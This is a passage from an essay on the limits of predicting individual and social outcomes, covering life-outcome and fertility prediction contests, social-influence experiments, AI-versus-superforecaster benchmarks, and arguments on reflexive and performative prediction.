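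A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured when the child was nine. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team predicted the same families badly. Length of life is even harder to predict, at least from social and demographic data. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of 0.013 for the best of several models, and most of the predicted ages at death fell between 76 and 82.

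A few thousand families may be too few for modern methods to learn from. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with a much larger dataset. It reports on PreFer, a contest in which 147 researchers used information from 2020 and earlier to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used official registers of the whole population, with about four million people to learn from and records of income, schooling, work, housing and family ties going back to 1995.

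Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only 15 per cent of the people in the registers had a child in those years, so a model that always predicted "no child" would be right 85 per cent of the time and would never find a birth. PreFer used the F1 score instead, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of people with a predicted birth who really had a child. Recall is the share of people who had a child for whom the model predicted one. Then

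F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and a model that finds no births scores 0. The best model using the registers had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, which gives an F1 of 0.59. For every 100 people who had a child, it identified 64 and wrongly predicted a child for about 52 others. The best model using the survey had an F1 of 0.76. It identified 66 of every 100 people who had a child and wrongly predicted a child for only about seven others.

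Births were more common in the survey sample, so these two scores are not directly comparable. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to between 0.63 and 0.68. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors, even though it was trained on about a thousand people and the other model on four million. Much of its advantage came from survey answers about whether and when people meant to have children. A model that used those answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it.

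Newer methods did not help much either. The winners in both parts used ensembles of decision trees, a well-established technique. With the registers, a fine-tuned language model and a neural network trained on people's life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59. Training on more than about 100,000 people made little difference. The contest ran in 2024, and the best AI models of late 2026 might do better. However, very different methods scored similarly, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. This suggests that the data limited the contestants more than their methods did. The registers they used contained no medical records or genetic data.

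Some of the shortfall must be due to chance. Two couples may want a child equally and start trying on the same day, yet one conceives in the first month and the other in the third year. Sivak and colleagues estimated the effect of this kind of chance by simulating people whose age, partnership and intentions fully determined whether they tried for a child. The simulations left to chance how easily and when they conceived, whether the pregnancy led to a birth, and whether contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 on simulated registers. The lower scores come from simulations in which contraceptive failure causes all unplanned births, which make up about 17 per cent of Dutch births, and the higher scores from simulations in which it causes only 1 per cent of births.

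On this estimate, chance events in conception and pregnancy account for 10% to 30% of the gap between the register model's score and a perfect one, and for 25% to almost 60% of the survey model's gap. The real ceilings on accuracy are probably lower, because in the simulation nobody changes their mind, splits up or meets someone new, and couples who want a child try continuously until they have one. A better understanding of fertility could raise the ceilings, but much of the necessary information, such as what happens in individual cells during a given month, will probably never be available for whole populations.

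### Irreducible error and learning error

Some of the same researchers later talked to the families to find out why the Fragile Families predictions had failed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) begins with people who share the same value on every recorded variable. Their outcomes can still differ, but any method that uses only those variables must give them all the same prediction, so the best it can do is predict their average outcome.

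This divides prediction error in two. Irreducible error comes from the spread of outcomes among people who look identical. Learning error comes from the model's failure to predict their true average. If X stands for the recorded variables, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²],

where the first term on the right is the irreducible error and the second is the learning error. Suppose three children look identical on paper and later have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. The best prediction for each is 3, which gives an average squared error of 2/3. A model that predicts 2.5 for all three has an average squared error of 11/12. The difference, 1/4, is the learning error, and it equals the square of the half point by which the model missed the true average.

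A superintelligence might reduce the learning error almost to zero. The irreducible error does not depend on the method, so reducing it would require more information about the children.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 families to find out what such information might be. They chose many children whose grades at 15 had been much better or much worse than the winning model predicted. On the four-point American scale, the model predicted 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His mother then put a stop to this, and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella had a happy early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle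 at school. Both children's circumstances changed after age nine, when the model's data ended.

In other cases the relevant facts already existed but the study had missed them. Lola did much better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The survey had not measured this help. Hennessey reported 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. The survey had measured her relationship with her mother, but too coarsely. At nine she said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. She later described physical fights and being thrown out of the house, so the same answer probably covered many children with far milder troubles.

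These explanations came after the event, though the person leading each interview did not know the child's actual or predicted grades. Many children lose a parent and keep up at school, so a forecaster who knew Bella's father would die could have lowered her predicted grades but could not have been sure of the result. The interviews also revealed no short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions accurate. What mattered differed from family to family; one boy, for example, had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

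Measuring more variables reduces irreducible error, because fewer people look identical, but it can increase learning error, because the model has fewer examples of each kind of person. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model limited to 1,000 variables and the interactions between pairs of them would have 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the contestants had grades for only 2,121 children. Data on more people would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. A superintelligence might need fewer examples if it had a good theory of how lives develop, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts have one.

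Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible without saying what information the forecaster has. They distinguish inherent randomness, which no amount of knowledge would remove, from error due to missing data, crude measurement or a poor model. By this standard, the error in Lola's case came from missing data, since a better questionnaire could have recorded the neighbour and the grandparents. Yan and Rahal add that nobody can tell how close present methods are to the limit of predictability, because nobody knows what data researchers will be able to collect or how powerful learning algorithms will become. They say that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future" and worry that talk of unpredictability could discourage policies that use forecasts to prevent harm.

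Lundberg and colleagues and Yan and Rahal disagree less than they seem to, mainly about how much to expect from better data. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a given set of variables, and they say that changing the prediction task can reduce it. Yan and Rahal thought early work with administrative records and children's essays had begun to allow high accuracy. PreFer, which they both co-authored with many others, has since tested the registers of an entire country and found only moderate accuracy. This doesn't refute their view, since PreFer lacked medical and genetic data, but it makes it less likely that bigger datasets will easily produce high accuracy.

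Their argument also counts against the strong claim. If the ceiling can't be known, nobody can know that it lies at an R² of 1, and the growth of small errors in chaotic systems is a reason to think it is lower. When Charles was nine, no record anywhere showed which room he would work in six years later. To predict the room from his state at that age, a machine would have had to simulate six years of family life, including every illness, quarrel and new video game.

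Prediction is much easier over short periods. Lundberg and colleagues are pessimistic about prediction, but they name outcomes a single day ahead as a likely exception, along with outcomes that closely follow their own past values. Park and colleagues cite work in which a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted that person's later behaviour. Anyone who knew in the first week of term that Charles had moved to the basement could probably have predicted his grades better than the winning model did with 12,942 variables.

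## Predicting crowds, markets and world events

The average grade across all the children in Charles's school year is much easier to predict than his own grade. One child moves to the basement and does worse than expected, another gets help from a neighbour and does better, and over thousands of children most of these surprises cancel out.

The errors cancel only if they are independent. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over n people is

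σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

As n grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. Suppose the correlation between any two of the ten million voters in the earlier turnout example is 0.01, which is too small to notice in a pair of neighbours. The standard deviation of turnout is then 4.6 percentage points instead of 0.015, and adding more voters no longer reduces it.

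A storm on polling day produces this kind of correlation from outside, but people can also produce it by copying one another. Suppose two equally good cafés open on the same square. If each customer tosses a coin to choose between them, each café's share after 10,000 customers will usually be between 49 and 51 per cent. Now suppose each café starts with one customer, and every newcomer picks a café with a probability equal to its share of customers so far. The first few choices then influence all the later ones, and a final share of 5 per cent is as likely as one of 50 or 95. Nobody could predict the final share when the cafés opened, but someone who watched the first hundred customers could predict it to within about 5 points.

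### The same songs in parallel groups

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with real people in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors, assigned at random, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate groups and also saw how many times earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Every group started with no downloads.

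Seeing the counts made hits bigger and flops smaller, and different songs became hits in different groups. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one of the groups that saw them and 40th in another. Quality, as measured by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, still mattered, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. In a second round, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the social influence and made success more unequal and harder to predict.

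A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song would have made the same forecast for all eight groups and been wrong about most of them. To predict the winner in a particular group, the forecaster would have needed to know who would arrive first and what they would happen to click on.

### How far a tweet spreads

Music Lab was small and artificial, and its researchers had little information about each visitor. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for similar limits in a setting with far more data. They collected 852 million tweets linking to popular English-language websites, posted by 51 million users in February 2015, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. Fewer than 3 per cent got ten or more. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and used them to make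 predictions for the last week.

The predictions could use only information available before a tweet was posted. This is much harder than the more common task of watching a tweet spread for an hour and then predicting its final reach. Similarly, film studios can forecast a film's total earnings quite well after its opening weekend, but that is too late to help them decide which film to make.

A tweet's topic was almost useless for predicting its success. Even when the models also used the past success of the same link, R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2, and the average success of the user's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, on the 183 million tweets with every kind of information available. A model that used only the user's past success did almost as well as one that used everything. Martin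 and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining error came from chance rather than a shortage of data, though they accepted that someone might later find a better predictor.

To separate the two explanations, they simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew everything that mattered. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, defined as the average number of new people to whom each person who shared it would spread it. Whether a particular follower shared it was left to chance. They ran 8 billion simulated cascades, 1,000 for each combination of starting user and infectiousness, and measured how much outcomes varied when both were the same. The best possible R² for a forecaster who knows only these two things is

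R² = 1 − Var(S | q, u) / Var(S),

where S is the size of the cascade, q the infectiousness of the post and u the user who started it.

When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched real tweets, this ceiling was 0.93. When infectiousness varied between posts by 15 per cent, it fell to 0.60, probably because more infectious posts have larger and more erratic cascades. The forecaster in these simulations knew each post's infectiousness exactly. In other simulations, all posts were equally infectious, but the forecaster had only a noisy estimate of their infectiousness. Increasing the noise from 20 to 30 per cent reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

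The simulation shows that a ceiling well below 1 is plausible, but it can't show where the ceiling is for real tweets. The researchers made its chance events random by design, whereas a real follower has reasons for sharing a post. Perhaps she has just argued with her brother about the same subject. A machine with this information about every follower could beat the simulated ceiling. But it would face the difficulties of predicting an individual millions of times over, and each error would affect its prediction of who sees the post next.

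Three of the same researchers discuss the wider problem in Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), *Prediction and explanation in social systems*. They imagine a "skill world", where success depends almost entirely on some quality of the song or tweet, and a "luck world", where it hardly depends on quality. In the luck world, even a perfect forecaster could do little better than predict average success for everything. For most social systems, nobody knows how close reality is to either extreme. Hofman and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can easily hide the difficulty of prediction. From the same tweets and the same model, one researcher could report "extremely accurate" predictions of which tweets would be popular, and another could report that 60 per cent of the variance in their reach was unexplained.

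Crowds are not always easier to predict than individuals. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time. Guessing that someone is at their usual place on Tuesday morning may be safer than guessing which song will be number one, even though the song's rank reflects the choices of thousands of people.

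### Scoring forecasts of world events

Wars, elections and interest-rate decisions combine both difficulties, since they depend on crowds and on a few powerful individuals. Forecasters usually give probabilities for such events, and the Brier score measures how good these are, with lower scores being better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

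Suppose a forecaster gives Brandt's party a 70 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it loses, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. If p is the true probability given the available information, and q is the forecast, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the learning error. If the party's chance is 70 per cent, the best possible forecaster can expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 90 per cent can expect 0.25, though they will score better whenever the party wins.

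*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test that uses this score to compare AI systems with people. Half of the questions in each round come from online forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

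Early in 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. In July it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which are often about one-off events and require more judgement than extending a series of numbers.

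This result came sooner than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey published in February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. However, "indistinguishable" scores may still differ. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each system's score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain, and the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. A p-value of 0.14 is too high to establish a difference but is hardly evidence that there is none. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlap considerably and that the results suggest parity rather than an AI lead.

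The larger weakness of the comparison is in the human scores, because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different ones. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Objections from the superforecasters' side

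Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and update their forecasts. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals, so working alone probably did lower the human scores. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions are easy to answer from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

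Its most serious objection was that AI systems could be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. That price is itself a forecast, since a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens will trade at about 36 cents when traders think the event has a 36 per cent chance. In an earlier round, forecasts by the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices matched the market but did not beat it.

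In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) then measured how much forecasters add to the information in market prices. Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and converted average Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Forecaster (August 2026) | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
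| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the market price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have scored better by repeating the market price than they did with their own forecasts. Three quarters of the 273 systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than a forecaster who copied that price.

Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts one by one. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, and each would have passed if it had been the only one tested. The standard was rather strict, because forecasters saw a price that was ten days old but were compared with the more accurate price on the day their forecasts were due. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written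 explanations refer to them, so copying is not a fault unique to AI.

Some builders of AI forecasters say that they beat the market easily. One told the blogger Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The builder didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits. His claim is compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can bet only on the few markets where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question.

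### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Each season it recruits ten professional forecasters with strong records and compares them with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same new questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot make the team.

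For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the correct answer and h is the probability the team of human professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the correct answer 80 per cent and the bots gave it 70 per cent, the bots score −13.4. The table gives the average scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and converts them into the typical ratio of the two probabilities.

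| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap with the professionals in the next. The summer difference between them was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), as was the change since spring. With only 99 shared questions in the spring, the margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the professionals or noticeably worse. Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

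Part of Good Judgment's criticism does not apply to these results, because the human forecasts are new and the professionals can work as a team. Good Judgment wrote in July, before the spring and summer results were out, that Metaculus's professionals had always led "by a large margin". Its point about the questions still applies. Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April, and all of them had answers by the end of May. Nobody has shown that bots match professionals on events several years away.

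In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, but public results also supported his new view. On 20 August, a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and bots held half of the top ten places.

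### Why parity does not reveal the ceiling

In April 2025, professional forecasters were well ahead of AI. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, a claim that requires a different kind of evidence. They reasoned that both tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it.

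Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no contest has shown AI clearly ahead of the best people. But it would also have held at this point if AI were about to overtake them. An improving system has to reach the human level before it can exceed it, so results at that level don't show whether it will stop there. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, calls their prediction a great test case and expects it to be settled within two years.

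The scores cannot settle the question now, because they do not separate irreducible error from learning error. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round with known answers, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083. Nearly all of that was irreducible if the true probabilities, given everything the superforecasters could have found out, were all close to 10 or 90 per cent, but nearly all of it was learning error if the events were practically certain to anyone who understood them properly. An election happens only once, so nobody can observe its true probability. Two forecasters with the same score might also share the same mistakes, particularly if they read the same news and market prices.

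If one forecaster does better than another with the same information, the weaker one had room to improve. It is harder to show that a forecaster has no room left. In the spring, Metaculus found that a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so the best bot could have improved. Adding more bots eventually made the team worse, though, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

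The best evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy comes from a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Prediction markets' typical errors were only 3 per cent smaller than a simple statistical model's for American football games and 6 per cent smaller for film earnings. One explanation is that the simple model already captured almost everything predictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly to keep the results in doubt. On football games, the markets' Brier scores were only about 0.04 better than those from answering 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus's questions, the professionals beat a similarly crude baseline by 0.13, so world events seem much more predictable than football.

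Computer chess suggests a higher limit on forecasting skill. Computers have kept improving since one first beat the world champion in 1997, and by Alexander's figures they can now give a top player a head start of more than two pawns and still win. They could not have improved that much if people had already been close to perfect play. However, a chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, whereas news reports leave out some of what a forecaster would need to predict a coup.

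Alexander used such comparisons to guess how good a forecaster could become. He imagined a prediction market run by very skilled people that stands at 50 per cent for an event that later happens. If AI improved on people only as much as those markets improved on simple models, the best possible AI would have given the event a 54 per cent chance on average. If it improved as much as chess computers have, it would have given 62 per cent. He admits that this is a rough calculation and that the true figure could lie well outside the range. A machine that estimated 62 per cent when the market stood at 50 could make a fortune by trading, but it would still be far from able to foresee what people will do.

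## People who can respond to a prediction

A prediction is reflexive if it changes the behaviour it is about, either because people learn of it or because someone treats them according to it. For example, a machine that traded on its forecasts would move the market price, and some traders who saw the new price might drop the plans the machine had forecast. A storm forecast isn't reflexive, because the storm takes the same path whether or not anyone has predicted it. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have used reflexivity and related ideas to argue that some behaviour can't be predicted, however intelligent the predictor. Most of these arguments don't depend on chaos or missing data.

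### The contrary person

Brandt's sister can defeat an announced prediction simply by being contrary. If a machine tells her that she will turn her head left, she turns it right. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a rational person of this kind can also defeat a prediction that nobody announces. His proof has three premises:

1. She has at least two options, is able to take any of them, and chooses rationally.
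2. Proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than any difference between the options.
3. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the information implies that she will turn left. By the third premise she works this out, and by the second she turns right. The prediction is false, so the information must contain an error. True information therefore cannot imply which way she will turn.

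Believers in predictability could easily answer the case where a prediction is announced by saying that the predictor could keep it secret. Scriven replied that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Under his premises, the predictor cannot make the prediction at all, so there is nothing to keep secret.

Scriven proposed an experiment to test whether someone could defy a predictor who knew everything about her. An ordinary person guesses whether she will choose left or right, and announces each guess before she chooses. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have said. If she defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024, so she has almost certainly defied an omniscient prediction at least once. Ismael (2016) puts the point more simply in *The Paradox of Predictability*. Most people think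 that they could adopt a policy of doing the opposite of whatever someone predicts, and that nothing would stop them.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a gap in Scriven's proof. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough computing power to finish his calculation, and the person he is predicting can defy him only if she had enough to repeat it. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once. But the predictor has to work out what she will do, including her calculations about him, and she has to work out his calculations about her. If each needs to do a million more steps than the other, they can't both have enough computing power, and whoever has more wins. If the predictor finishes and she doesn't, she never learns the prediction and it can come true.

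Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a person who escapes it. They deny that one person could escape every possible predictor, since she would have to be capable of endless calculation. Their reply seems right, and it matters a great deal for a superintelligence, which would have far more computing power than Brandt's sister. She could match it only with help from a machine about as powerful.

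The reply fails for announced predictions, because she needs no computing power to hear one. The machine could still correctly predict that she will turn right if it announces "left" and keeps its real prediction in a sealed envelope. If one machine announces "left" and another announces "right", she can't defy both when those are her only options. Scriven notes that a person with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors.

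It is also hard to use a prediction without revealing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to cover him. The agent has announced nothing, but the man now knows that the agent expects another accident, and he may prove the agent wrong by driving more carefully. Scriven advises a predictor who has secret, useful data about an opponent to wait until there is a great deal to gain before acting on it, because acting on it makes later success less likely.

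### Sherlock Holmes and the published poll

The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar argument about whole economies in 1928. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

He illustrated the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing from London to Dover by train, with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit, and the train stops once, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. If both men have perfect foresight, neither has a reason to end this chain of reasoning at any particular step.

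Real people usually stop this kind of reasoning quite early. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* reports an experiment that measured how many steps of reasoning players' moves showed. When the other players were computer programs, 64 per cent of participants showed one step and 25 per cent showed two. When the others were human, the figures were 40 and 43 per cent. A Moriarty who knew that Holmes would stop after two steps could catch him by taking one more. The regress prevents prediction only when both sides reason equally well, and few people could match a superintelligence.

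Morgenstern's claim about public forecasts was too strong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on elections from the same year showed that a forecast can still come true if the forecaster accounts for its effect.

Suppose a pollster knows that Brandt's party would get 60 per cent of the vote if the last published forecast showed a dead heat. Some voters like to help the underdog, so each point above 50 in the forecast costs the party a quarter of a point on the day. If x is the published forecast and R(x) the result it leads to, both in per cent, then

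R(x) = 60 − 0.25(x − 50).

If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the party gets 57.5. If she publishes 57.5, it gets about 58.1. The forecast is correct when R(x) = x, which gives 1.25x = 72.5, or x = 58. Publishing 58 lowers the party's share by two points, to exactly 58 per cent. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

The general case can be proved with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, from 0 to 100, and the result runs up the side on the same scale. The curve R starts on the left edge, at or above the bottom corner, and ends on the right edge, at or below the top corner. If R is continuous, meaning it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right at some point, where the forecast equals the result.

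The assumption of continuity can fail. Scriven pointed out that an underdog effect may begin as soon as the forecast shows a candidate winning. Suppose the party would get 55 per cent after any forecast of 50 or less, but 48 per cent after any forecast above 50, because some of its supporters then desert it. Any forecast of 50 or less would be too low and any forecast above 50 would be too high, so the pollster could not publish a correct one. Small jumps do little harm. R always moves in tiny steps because votes come in whole numbers, but the pollster can still get within about one step of the truth.

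Even when a correct public forecast exists, it can be difficult to find. The pollster has to know R, and *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls this a stringent requirement because R depends on how far people will believe her. A superintelligence might estimate R better than any pollster, but each election happens once, so it can see the effect of only one final forecast. For markets, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

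There can also be more than one correct forecast. If all of a bank's customers do whatever they expect the others to do, and they believe the forecast, then a forecast of a run will cause one and a forecast of calm will prevent one. Either forecast would be correct, mainly because the forecaster chose the outcome by announcing it. Palacio-Vera finds that in such cases a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

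### Performative prediction

Most predictions about people today are not published. A bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan and charges a higher interest rate if default seems likely. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical theory of such reflexive predictions, which they call "performative".

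In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ learns from data that stay the same whichever model anyone uses. In this theory the data depend on the model, and D(θ) stands for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using it. A model is stable if it is the best possible model for the data it produces:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)),

where Risk is the average error. If the bank collects new data while using a stable model and trains again, it gets the same model back. The correct poll forecast of 58 per cent is stable in the same way.

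Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by 0.2 points. If the bank starts by predicting 70 per cent, it will observe 74 per cent. If it then predicts 74 per cent, it will observe 74.8 per cent, and repeated retraining will bring it towards 75 per cent, where the prediction matches the observed rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the measure of error is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

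An unstable prediction can have a smaller error than a stable one. The stable prediction of 75 per cent has an expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², of 0.1875. If the bank predicts 83.3 per cent instead, the true default rate rises to 76.7 per cent and the score improves to 0.1833. The bank is exaggerating the risk, but its error falls because more borrowers default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows a coin-tossing example in the paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to predict well learning and steering. Part of a machine's excellent record of predicting people may come from steering rather than foresight.

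Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case with no stable prediction, a numerical version of the contrary person. An event happens if the model gives it a probability below one half, and doesn't happen otherwise. Retraining the model makes its prediction alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. The best a forecaster can do is predict 50 per cent every time, which requires no knowledge of the event.

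In a weaker sense, accuracy is always possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can make predictions that hold up statistically however people react to them, but finds that such predictions are often undesirable. In the contrary case, for example, a forecaster who alternated between 49 and 50 per cent would see the event happen every second time, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average. But they would be useless for predicting what would happen next, except to someone who knew the rule behind the event.

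### Tossing a coin

Someone who can't out-think a predictor can choose at random instead. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Holmes and Moriarty are in the same position when each chooses a railway station, since Moriarty wins if they choose the same one and Holmes wins if they don't.

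Suppose the second player decides by tossing a fair coin. If the first player chooses heads with probability q, the probability of a match is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. A superintelligence in the first player's seat would win half the time, and so would a child. A machine with a fast camera might read a coin in mid-air, and dice too are predictable in principle. Scriven therefore suggested a device that relies on quantum events, which on the view of quantum theory he thought best supported are random even in principle.

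With n equally likely options, the predictor's chance of success falls to 1/n. Scriven gave a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union is about to attack one of two American cities, and the United States has enough antimissile missiles to give one city a 75 per cent chance of stopping the attack. If the attacker chooses at random, the defence succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent. If the attacker adds three more cities, this falls to 15 per cent. Cleverer analysts would not raise either figure, but better missiles or a spy who learned which city was chosen would.

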